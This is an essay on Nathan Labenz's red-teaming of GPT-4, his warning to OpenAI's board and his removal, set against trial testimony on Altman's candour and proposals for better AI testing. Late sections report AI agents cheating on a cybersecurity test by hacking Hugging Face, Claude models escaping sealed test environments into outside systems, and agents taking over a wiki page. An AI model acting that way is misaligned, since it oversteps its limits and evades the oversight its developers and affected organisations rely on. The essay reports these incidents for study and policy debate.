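Nathan Labenz writes in his essay that he told OpenAI he supported launching GPT-4 because the good would dramatically outweigh the bad. He also told the company that it was nowhere close to having the model under control, and that without advances in safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

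In this argument, ability and control are separate. The training that makes a model capable and helpful doesn't teach it to refuse requests. That takes further work, and Labenz thought the methods for it had fallen behind the model's abilities. Over two months, he had seen the model match experts on many routine tasks, but the one serious attempt at control he saw failed within minutes.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Labenz thought GPT-4 might harm its user or help somebody do something terrible, but he didn't think it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A stronger model with equally poor control might cause one, and nothing he had seen suggested that control would be much better by the time OpenAI built such a model.

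Other evidence supports the first part of this account. OpenAI's own examples from GPT-4-early show that the model was capable and very rarely refused requests. Adler, who had seen the work from inside OpenAI, agreed with Labenz in 2025 that the early refusals were "very brittle".

The claim about the trend is weaker. Labenz could judge the model's ability fairly well by comparing its answers with published results for older models. To judge control, he had three or four unfinished versions from the first two months of a six-month project. These showed that control was poor in October 2022, but not how quickly OpenAI would improve it. The company could have helped him judge that by describing its plans, which is why its silence bothered him so much.

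He also didn't say how capable a model has to be before poor control becomes unacceptable, though he was asking OpenAI for such a threshold. It would be unfair to expect an unpaid tester to supply one, but without it OpenAI could accept everything he reported and still disagree with him about what to do next.

### The meeting with the board member

Labenz first went to a few friends and contacts in AI safety research. Some held influential positions, and he thought they were the people he knew who were most likely to have heard of OpenAI's plans or of a reason not to worry. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible account of its abilities. They agreed that the gap between what GPT-4 could do and how well it was controlled was worrying, but they were relying only on his description, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

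Almost all of the people Labenz consulted told him to speak to a member of the board and not to "blow it up". They said the board included serious people who cared about long-term safety and would listen if he had news for them. His contacts then put him in touch with a board member.

Near the end of his two months of testing, Labenz met with a board member, expecting them to know roughly as much about the model as he did. The member had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was quite good, but hadn't used it. Labenz remembers the member saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to."

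He describes those words as almost tattooed on his brain, but accepts that he has recalled them so often that his memory may be distorted. He reports the same remark in his essay, but he wrote it in the same week as the podcast, so it does little to confirm his memory.

Labenz had brought reports, but he mainly asked the board member to try the model instead of taking his word for it. He also asked the member, as a director, to look into whether control was falling behind. The member thanked him for raising the issue and promised to look into it.

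His astonishment is easy to understand, because he had got the model two months earlier simply by being a customer. OpenAI's board also had the unusual job of making sure that very powerful AI turned out well for everyone, which would be hard to do from a demonstration. Directors of most companies don't test the products themselves, and OpenAI's had little or no pay and no shares, but Labenz puts some of the blame on the member. If you are on the board when GPT-4 first becomes available and don't bother to try it, he writes, "that's on you".

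### How his time on the red team ended

Soon after the meeting, the staff running the red team asked Labenz to join a video call. They told him they had heard he was talking to people, that this was not appropriate, and that they were ending his part in the project.

He later worked out that another member of the red team, whom he had consulted, had told OpenAI. He thinks this person feared that more companies would race to build such powerful systems if word spread that they were possible. Labenz didn't share this fear, but Adler says that some of OpenAI's own staff worried mainly that GPT-4 would set off a race, while others worried mainly about harmful uses of it.

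On the call, Labenz said in his defence that he had spoken to a few trusted people, who had directed him to a board member. He said he hadn't gone to the press or posted anything online, and that OpenAI had given him nothing else to work with. In his retelling, the staff answered that this was between him and God, but that he was out of the programme. He told them he hoped they would expand it, because they needed a major investment in safety before releasing this model and a hundred times more before the next.

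The board member then wrote to Labenz. According to the essay, the member had looked into the matter, and the OpenAI team had said that Labenz was not to be trusted. As Labenz paraphrases the note in the podcast, the member had learned that he was guilty of "indiscretions" (the exact word, he says) and would handle things internally from then on. The member also gave him some reassurance that they would keep trying to make sure OpenAI did things safely. Labenz heard nothing more about any investigation.

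He has described the end of his involvement differently over the years:

| When | How he says it ended |
|---|---|
| March 2023, The Cognitive Revolution | "Eventually the program wound down" |
| November 2023, Nathan Labenz's essay | OpenAI removed him for talking to people outside the company |
| November 2023, podcast in 80,000 Hours | OpenAI removed him for "talking to some people" |
| 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* | OpenAI dismissed him for taking his concerns to the board |

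The first version is misleading because it leaves out how Labenz's involvement ended. He said in November that he had held that part back. In March he had mentioned sending reports to the programme's staff and to some of OpenAI's wider leadership. If he did, the board member may not have been the only senior person to hear from him.

The change between 2023 and 2025 matters more, because punishing a tester for going to the board is more serious than punishing him for telling outsiders about a secret product. Labenz's earlier versions better support the milder reading. He says the other tester warned OpenAI that Labenz was "considering" some escalation, so the warning may have come before he met the board member, and OpenAI's staff may not have known about the meeting until he mentioned it on the call. The Cognitive Revolution also listed the removal as being "over conversations" in the topics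 for the 2023 episode. The 2025 version is one sentence in an introduction, and he was probably just shortening the story, but anyone who knows only that sentence will think worse of OpenAI than his fuller account justifies.

### Confidentiality and the missing route upwards

OpenAI had a reasonable case. GPT-4 was an unreleased product, far ahead of anything the public had seen, and rumours about it were already circulating. Labenz had told well-connected people in the field what it could do. A company that shows its secrets to dozens of outsiders can't let each of them decide who else should know. He had also told the staff that he meant to speak to someone, without saying whether that person would be outside the company, which would worry most managers.

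None of that applies to his conversation with the board member. A director helps govern the company, so telling one about a safety problem reveals nothing to an outsider. Talking to the other tester wasn't much of a leak either, since that person already had the model. The confidentiality case depends on his conversations with friends, and he went to them because he didn't know whom to approach. If OpenAI had named a senior person outside the red-team staff to hear testers' concerns, he could have gone to that person first. That would have taken OpenAI very little effort and protected its secrets better than the silence did.

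The end of the exchange with the board member also shows a weakness in the board's oversight. The member apparently asked the OpenAI team about Labenz and accepted its opinion of him, although he was complaining partly about that team's work. Ending the correspondence was prudent, since Labenz seemed to have broken a confidence, but the member then had to rely on the company for information about the company, unless the member also tried the model as Labenz had asked. Labenz doesn't know whether the member did.

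OpenAI also lost a tester who, by his own account, was one of the most engaged on the team. More than four months remained before the release, and Labenz never got to test the later versions before the public did.

OpenAI still talked to Labenz after removing him, and he says their dialogue got "significantly better". He advised the company to tell future testers more, partly because showing people such a model without explanation might radicalise some of them, and they could do something much more drastic than consult a few friends. The staff took this fairly well. In 2023, when OpenAI was funding projects on how the public could help decide what AI should do, it put him in touch with one of the funded groups so that he could advise it.

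Neither OpenAI nor the board member seems to have responded publicly to Labenz's account. The closest thing to a response from OpenAI is his report that its staff told him privately he had seen the project at a very early stage. He found this at least partly convincing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, later described something similar. According to *openai 8 the right to warn*, he says the company gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about its security with the board, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him. This too is one man's account of his own dismissal. If both men are right, OpenAI twice treated going to the board, or preparing to, as a kind of misconduct. Aschenbrenner's case would be clearer, because he was an employee and says he was punished for sharing the memo with the board itself.

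The law would have given Labenz little help. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" about serious risks. The signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient, mainly because they focus on illegal activity. It wasn't illegal to train a model that refused too little, and Labenz wasn't an employee.

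### Why he did not go to the press or Congress

Labenz writes in the essay that he considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but decided to pause and do more analysis first. He had also neglected the rest of his life for two months.

Labenz's better reason for not going to the press was that he could still do so later, whereas he couldn't take the story back once a newspaper had it. OpenAI said it had plans, the board member had promised to look into the problem, and the release was still some way off, so he would lose little by waiting. But if OpenAI had released the "safety" version to the public that winter, he would have spoken too late to prevent it.

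Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin non-profit that supports worried insiders, says they can raise such a concern inside the company, with a regulator or in public. He told The Cognitive Revolution that, as he recalled, more than 70 per cent of people who go to the American financial regulator have raised the matter internally first. Labenz also started internally. But in 2022 the United States had no regulator for models like GPT-4, so after going to the board he had almost no options besides staying silent or going to the press.

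### Why ChatGPT reassured him

A few weeks after Labenz's removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. He was relieved by the better refusals, and also that OpenAI had released the weaker model when it had a much stronger one with obvious commercial value. He concluded that OpenAI was using GPT-3.5 to learn how people would misuse a chatbot while the stakes were fairly low, and that it would apply the lessons to GPT-4.

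When Labenz explained this in March 2023, he said that he was inferring it and that nobody at OpenAI had told him. Adler later confirmed part of it, saying that when ChatGPT launched, OpenAI did not consider GPT-4 ready in terms of its preparation and safety measures. He didn't say that the company had planned ChatGPT as a trial run, and he thought it was harder to explain why OpenAI launched it at all and so quickly. So Labenz was right that OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back, but he may have seen more strategy in the launch than there was.

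His view of gradual release also changed. In August 2023 he wrote to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he was increasingly worried about a "compute overhang". By this he meant that if the chips and data for a powerful model already exist, someone will eventually find a way to combine them. A company that keeps its best model secret then doesn't prevent the advance, and may only make it more sudden. Releasing models step by step lets people find problems while the models are still fairly weak. Labenz had thought this argument self-serving when OpenAI made it, but now considered it more likely right than wrong.

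### Why he spoke in November 2023, and his verdict on OpenAI

The board's dismissal of Sam Altman that month prompted Labenz's public account. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and Labenz thought he had seen a possible example. He reasoned that the board member he met would have tried GPT-4 if Altman had made its importance clear. Labenz didn't believe his complaint had caused the dismissal, and said at most it might have planted a seed.

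Labenz had kept quiet about his fraud prompt partly because OpenAI had previously shown him what he called "a little bit of tit for tat," and he didn't want more. By late November, people were trying to understand the company, and he trusted its staff to see that he was trying to help.

In the essay, Labenz is surprisingly warm about OpenAI. He gives it "a ton of credit" and says that after a slow start it had struck an impressive balance between spreading the technology and investing in long-term safety. Altman had said in January 2023 that the bad outcome from AI could be "lights out for all of us", and Labenz was glad to hear him admit it. Labenz also writes that he probably wouldn't have worked nearly as hard in 2022 if he had known about OpenAI's large study with Microsoft of what GPT-4 could do. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a new Superalignment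 team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It also joined other developers in promising the White House that outsiders would test their models before release, which resembled something Labenz had asked for in his red-team report.

Most of these are promises or statements, and a company can announce a safety team much more easily than it can delay a product. Labenz's strongest evidence is that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months after it could have sold it. When Wiblin asked about his change of mind, Labenz said that OpenAI's efforts were clearly not the negligent ones he had once feared, but that reasonable efforts are "not necessarily adequate".

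His opinion of the company had changed much more than his argument had. In the same essay he complains that OpenAI never really got GPT-4 under control. He calls himself an "adoption accelerationist and a hyper-scaling pauser", meaning that people should use existing models as widely as possible while developers hold off on training one a hundred times bigger. That is very close to what he told OpenAI in 2022, when he supported the launch of GPT-4 and worried about its successor.

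### What he has said since

One reason for Labenz's trust had been OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team, which he had praised as a tangible commitment that people could hold the company to. That reason looked weaker six months later, in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned. Leike said he had fundamental disagreements with OpenAI's leaders and had struggled to get the resources he needed, including computing power. Labenz discussed the news in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus* and said that Leike seemed to be resigning "pretty much in protest".

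When Labenz interviewed Adler in May 2025, he was still fairly generous to OpenAI. He again described being "freaked out" by the "safety" version and relieved by ChatGPT. He thought it quite possible that OpenAI's leaders were sincere and doing their best, though with too little time for many critical decisions. But he also said that critics, former employees and governments were doing valuable work by putting pressure on the company.

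By the time Labenz interviewed Koch later that year, he was trying to help other people in his old position. He had donated modestly to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, helped it raise money and done some volunteer work. The initiative lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information or where they work, and it can connect them with lawyers. Labenz said he would have loved that kind of support in 2022. He could have asked an expert whether his worry was reasonable, and whom to tell, without describing GPT-4 to his friends.

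## Does other evidence support his account of what the board knew?

Labenz claims that in late 2022 a member of OpenAI's board had not used GPT-4. He inferred that Altman wasn't telling the board what it needed to know, and suggested that this might help explain why the board dismissed Altman a year later. Nobody else has confirmed his conversation with the board member. But several former directors and executives have since said, some under oath, that Altman kept people poorly informed.

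### A trial about something else

Most of the sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded it early on. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman, so they asked former colleagues about his honesty and safety. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

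Musk lost on 18 May because he had sued too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California law gave him three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment. The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had missed both deadlines, and the judge immediately adopted its finding. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported that finding, which concerned only the deadlines. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal.

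The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what the witnesses said about the board. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that the judge said during the trial that the case depended on whom the jurors would believe. But the jurors reached their verdict without having to decide whether the former directors were right about Altman.

### What the directors heard about products

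Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, joined the board in 2021 and resigned after the attempt to remove Altman failed. She made her best-known claim in a podcast interview in May 2024, two years before the trial. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the board took so long to act because he always had a harmless-sounding explanation. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

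Toner repeated the broader complaint at the trial. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, she testified that the board often learned of big developments at OpenAI from Twitter instead of from Altman.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported Toner's account of ChatGPT's release. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that the trial also revealed that she had passed information about OpenAI to Musk after he left. Toner's version had been public for two years by then, so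 Zilis's testimony isn't entirely independent of it. Still, two former directors agree about a specific event.

ChatGPT ran on an older model, and Labenz believes that it attracted more users in its first days than anyone at OpenAI had guessed, so Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention. If so, he misjudged its importance but wasn't hiding anything. But that would not answer Toner's complaint that this kind of thing kept happening.

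Labenz had taken the launch of ChatGPT as a sign that OpenAI was being careful. He didn't know that the board, according to Toner, had learned of the launch from social media.

### What they could learn about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, that was supposed to review models before deployment. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it.

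According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell was worried about the precedent, though she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk. She wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

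Her reasoning is close to what Labenz had told OpenAI in 2022, when he worried less about GPT-4 than about its successor. But her testimony gives weaker support to his account of what the board knew. Microsoft released the model, and TechCrunch doesn't report her saying what OpenAI's directors knew about it. Whether a company completed a review also doesn't establish what it told its directors.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a different problem in recorded testimony. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Big Technology identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in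 November 2023, about a year after Labenz's meeting.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's answer doesn't establish that, because it concerns only what Altman told her. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profits, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His testimony doesn't establish Molo's claim either, because he had no knowledge of his own about the release and, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo had asked him to assume the facts were true.

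Altman made the statement to Murati, not to the board, but it still matters because directors usually learn about safety reviews from executives. If Murati is right, even the executive in charge of the technology could not rely on what Altman told her about which models needed a review, and the directors were further from the work than she was.

Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until November 2023, testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She cited Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from OpenAI's senior leaders. OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She said doubts had been growing about whether the non-profit's board really oversaw the business, as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

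Altman rejected this picture of him, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Molo questioned him about statements by Murati and other former colleagues, he repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Neither article reports a reply from him about the launch of ChatGPT or the safety reviews.

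Altman's critics had motives of their own. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after trying to remove him, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. But a grudge doesn't easily explain Murati's testimony, since she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. The complaints about his honesty also predate the trial. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, confirmed in court that in 2023, when he was a director, he wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

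The claim that the board was poorly informed about products is well supported, at least for ChatGPT. The evidence about safety reviews is weaker. Campbell describes a review that came too late, and Murati describes a false assurance, but neither account shows what the directors heard about the model in question.

### The director who had not tried GPT-4

None of this confirms Labenz's meeting. The closest event in time is the launch of ChatGPT, a few weeks later. It makes his story easier to believe, because a board that Altman hadn't told about a public product could well have included someone who had never used an unreleased one. Labenz told his story six months before Toner's interview, so he can't have based it on what she said, though he already knew that the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour.

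However, Toner says the directors didn't know that ChatGPT was coming, while the member Labenz met already knew about GPT-4 and had seen a demonstration. Nothing in Labenz's account suggests that anyone had refused to let the member use the model, so the member may not have asked. That would be a different problem from the one Toner describes, a chief executive not telling the board about a product.

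Labenz also blamed Altman for not making clear to the board member how important GPT-4 was. But he based this on one conversation and didn't know what Altman had told the board. Altman may have played the model down, or he may have praised it at length to a director who had heard many such speeches. Even OpenAI's staff had found the early base model hard to judge.

Toner, McCauley and Zilis could all say whether they had used GPT-4 by the autumn of 2022, but none of them seems to have done so publicly. Their testimony about how Altman usually behaved makes Labenz's claim about the board member more plausible, but it can't show that the claim is true. The claim is credible but still unconfirmed.

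### Why the board dismissed Altman

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within days the company agreed to take him back. Labenz recorded his account during these events, when even people at OpenAI were guessing at why the board had fired Altman. "I'm not saying I know what happened," Labenz said. His main outside evidence was a statement by OpenAI's chief operating officer, who had blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

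When 80,000 Hours republished the account the following month, Wiblin cautioned that basically every party to the dispute insisted it had not been about a specific disagreement over safety or strategy. He acknowledged that Labenz's explanation was in some tension with what journalists had found. But he still thought it plausible that the directors had doubted whether OpenAI's leaders treated the work with enough seriousness or integrity.

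WilmerHale, a law firm hired in December 2023 by a committee of OpenAI's reconstituted board, carried out the most thorough investigation. It conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI wrote that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. OpenAI also wrote that the directors had acted within their powers but hurriedly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

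This is strong evidence against the idea that the board dismissed Altman because it thought a product was dangerous. But Labenz suggested that Altman had failed to tell the directors what mattered, and OpenAI's summary of the review is compatible with that. OpenAI lists statements to investors, customers and partners among the things that did not cause the dismissal, but it does not list statements to the board. The reviewers also concluded that the board had accurately described its reasons in its public announcement, in which it complained of a lack of candour. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether that complaint was justified.

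OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation's findings. When the committee released the summary, it also expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board. The investigators may have looked closely at the launch of ChatGPT or at what directors knew about GPT-4, but the public can't see what they found.

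Toner's account of the dismissal has been fairly consistent. In 2024 she disputed the theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors. At the trial she said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She testified that a starting point was when Sutskever confided his own concerns. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. In the 2024 interview she also said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, and that the board was already talking seriously about dismissing him.

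Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of pitting executives against one another. Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and told the court he had done so to keep the company from being destroyed.

Murati had a similar complaint about how Altman managed people. She testified that she was concerned about him telling one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite". She also testified about safety, describing the review that Altman told her was unnecessary, but her main concern was his honesty with colleagues. She wanted him to stay, pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, and feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Toner, however, testified that Murati's own conversations with the board had contributed to its decision. She said Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising her own influence on the outcome.

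According to the directors, poor communication with the board helped cause the dismissal. At least one of the problems, the ChatGPT launch that Toner cited, occurred in the same season as Labenz's meeting. But most of the specific events that she and the other directors describe took place in 2023, and none of the directors is known to have mentioned GPT-4's outside testing or a tester's warning. The member Labenz met may not have been on the board by then, since its membership had changed and Zilis, for one, had left. Labenz's guess about the kind of problem was largely right, but there is no evidence that his own complaint had anything to do with the dismissal.

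## What changes did the testers ask for, and what came of them?

While Labenz took his worry to one company's board, other testers used the attention GPT-4 received in spring 2023 to ask for changes in how the whole industry tests and releases models. Companies and governments have since adopted several of these ideas, usually in a weaker form. The biggest change, letting outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, came only in late 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

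### Defences for courts and schools

In computer security, a red team attacks a system and a blue team repairs and defends it. Ovadya told Marketplace that this approach was too narrow for GPT-4, which could also damage public institutions and trust. Making the model safer isn't enough to protect them, because a lot of harm can come from requests that nobody would want the model to refuse.

For example, one person could use GPT-4 to write thousands of plausible claims in an afternoon and overwhelm the clerks of a small-claims court. Each claim looks legitimate, so OpenAI can hardly train the model to refuse to write them. But someone who had the model before its release could use it to build a program that groups near-identical claims and flags suspicious ones, and the court could have that program running on the day the public got the model.

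Ovadya calls this violet teaming. In a *Wired* passage quoted on slides from the American National Academies, he defined it as identifying how a system might harm an institution or public good, then supporting people who use the same system to build defences. His example was a tool that reads large amounts of text to detect whether someone is using AI for fraud or manipulation. He saw little economic incentive for companies to slow down, so he wanted the defences built as fast as possible.

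Violet teaming is hard to fit into the testing period before a release. A court needs a budget, a supplier and trained staff before it can use a new program, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 for only about six months. Violet teaming also means showing an unreleased model to many more people. OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team for discussing GPT-4 with a few contacts, so it was unlikely to brief the court service.

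Within months, Titus and Russell (2023) proposed violet teaming as a framework for responsible AI in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*. Their proposal still falls far short of a developer holding back a model while an institution gets ready.

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a related argument. He wrote that the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defensive systems, according to Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Ovadya had wanted the defences in place before the public got a dangerous model, whereas Pachocki used the need for them as a reason to build the next model sooner. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, though Pachocki also hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily.

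### Citizens' panels

Ovadya proposed citizens' panels to help decide what a model may do, because he didn't think it was enough to trust the companies, or to give everyone the technology and hope for the best. An organiser picks a small group by lottery so that it resembles the population, and pays the members for their time. The members learn about the question, discuss it and make recommendations to the company.

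Röttger's "awful but lawful" content would be a natural subject for a panel. If OpenAI had to decide whether its model should write insulting jokes about religion, a hundred people from several countries might hear from comedians, clergy and content moderators, then recommend that the model mock beliefs but not believers. OpenAI could reject the advice, but it would know what a fair sample of informed people thought.

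Marketplace reports that the European Union has used a similar process, and that Meta, on Ovadya's advice, ran small pilots in five countries on what Facebook should do about climate misinformation. Twitter agreed to try something similar in 2022, but then almost everyone Ovadya was working with there lost their jobs.

The Twitter case illustrates the main objection, that a company can drop a panel as easily as it set one up. Speed is another problem. Ovadya was looking for methods that could keep up with technological change. Climate misinformation changes little from year to year, but Labenz saw three or four versions of GPT-4 in two months.

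OpenAI showed some interest in public decision-making by funding projects on it in 2023, but paying for research doesn't commit a company to following the public's decisions. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a similar limit at events where members of the public try to make AI models misbehave. After 26 interviews and visits to three such events, they concluded that the public can evaluate systems companies have already built but can't directly shape those still in development.

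### A public ledger and a warning label

Frase had experience with operational tests of major defence systems, which try out equipment in realistic conditions. She wanted testing of GPT-4 to continue once people were using it, and she wanted a public ledger of incidents, like the existing systems for reporting cyberattacks and consumer fraud.

A ledger might have helped with Labenz's fraud prompt. By his account, for months only he and OpenAI knew that it still worked. If he had been able to enter it in a public record, without its exact wording, other people could have asked OpenAI at each update whether it had fixed the problem.

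A ledger would have its own weaknesses. A popular model would collect more reports than an obscure one even if it were safer, and nobody could calculate a failure rate without knowing how many people had used each model. Companies also have little reason to report their own embarrassing incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that already existed in 2023, relies heavily on press reports instead, so it tends to miss incidents that journalists don't hear about.

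Other reporting systems have since appeared. SecurityBrief describes a scheme in which OpenAI invites outsiders to report unsafe behaviour by its models, separately from ordinary software faults. These reports go to OpenAI, whereas Frase wanted a public record. The questionnaire in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* asks developers whether they use incident reports, including those shared by other organisations, but they can simply answer yes. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office.

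Events in 2026 strengthened Frase's case. Jeremy Kahn reports evidence that OpenAI failed to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents took over a page on a German wiki. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI may dispute that number, but the public shouldn't need a lawsuit to find out roughly how many incidents there have been.

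Kingsley made a simpler proposal, telling Murgia that companies should clearly advertise the harms and risks, "like a nutrition label", so that people would know which problems were common. Pakzad found that GPT-4 made up more facts in Farsi than in English, so a single hallucination rate on the label would have misled users of one language or the other.

OpenAI's system card contains much of the information such a label would need, but few customers will read 60 pages. The closest thing to an independent label may be Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which awards points for disclosures. For example, OpenAI gets a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can block it. But the score measures openness, so a company could score well by disclosing a product's dangers without fixing them.

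### Connecting the model to the internet

The testers Murgia interviewed shared a concern about OpenAI's newly launched plug-ins, which let ChatGPT book trips and order groceries through services such as Expedia and Instacart. Hernández-Orallo pointed out that GPT-4 was "frozen", unable to remember or keep learning, and asked what would happen if it got internet access. Hendrycks worried about a world with humans "out of the loop". He asked what would happen if a chatbot could publish someone's private information, get into their bank account or send the police to their house, and he wanted much more robust safety evaluations first.

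OpenAI replied that it had tested the plug-ins before launching them. There was also a decent case for the plug-ins, since a chatbot that can look things up has less need to guess, and ordering the wrong groceries is a small harm. But White's chemistry experiments had already shown how much more the model could do with tools.

In 2022 Labenz's version of GPT-4 had trouble using the web to find out whether the Queen was dead. By 2026 the laboratories were running agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself. That summer OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, adds that Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations. ITPro also mentions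 that an Australian government website was hacked.

Hendrycks and Hernández-Orallo were right about the general danger, but it didn't come from shopping plug-ins. In the Hugging Face and Claude cases, the agents were running in the developers' own tests, and nobody had meant them to act on those systems. This complicates Hendrycks's remedy, because a more demanding evaluation doesn't help if the model can break out of it.

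It also suggests that a red team like GPT-4's comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In Apollo's view, some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo evaluates AI models and would benefit from more access, but the incident supports its argument.

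### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI responded most directly to its experience with outside testers by creating the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join a standing group that it could call on at any stage of a model's development, instead of recruiting new people before each big release. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

The terms address some of the complaints about the GPT-4 project. OpenAI promised to pay everyone in a testing project, so nobody would have to work unpaid, as Labenz had. It wanted members from more parts of the world, with no conflicts of interest and preferably fluent in more than one language. Members could discuss general methods with each other between projects, which might have helped the testers whose prompts made GPT-4 look weaker than it was. OpenAI might also ask them to test models that were already in use, which is part of what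 Frase wanted.

But a member might work as little as five to ten hours a year, which is no more than the lowest figure Murgia gave for the GPT-4 testers. OpenAI would still choose who tested what, and it could keep members bound to confidentiality indefinitely. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't promise to explain to members what happens to their findings, or name anyone they can approach if the staff running a project don't listen. OpenAI described the network as a complement to measures such as outside audits.

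### Does red teaming prove anything?

Some scholars think red teaming is overrated. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises, including GPT-4's, and reviewed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, which version of a model to test or what to do with the results. One exercise might look for risks to national security, and another for anything "harmful". Testers with little time sometimes kept testing the same kind of risk because it was an easy way to get bad answers.

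Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. GPT-4's was one of them, but OpenAI didn't publish all of the testers' attacks. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable, but they argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They think the public discussion of red teaming does more to reassure regulators than to solve the problem.

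President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Singh and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models it considers riskiest to disclose how they carry out adversarial testing. If a law requires testing but defines it vaguely, a company could comply with a few undemanding sessions.

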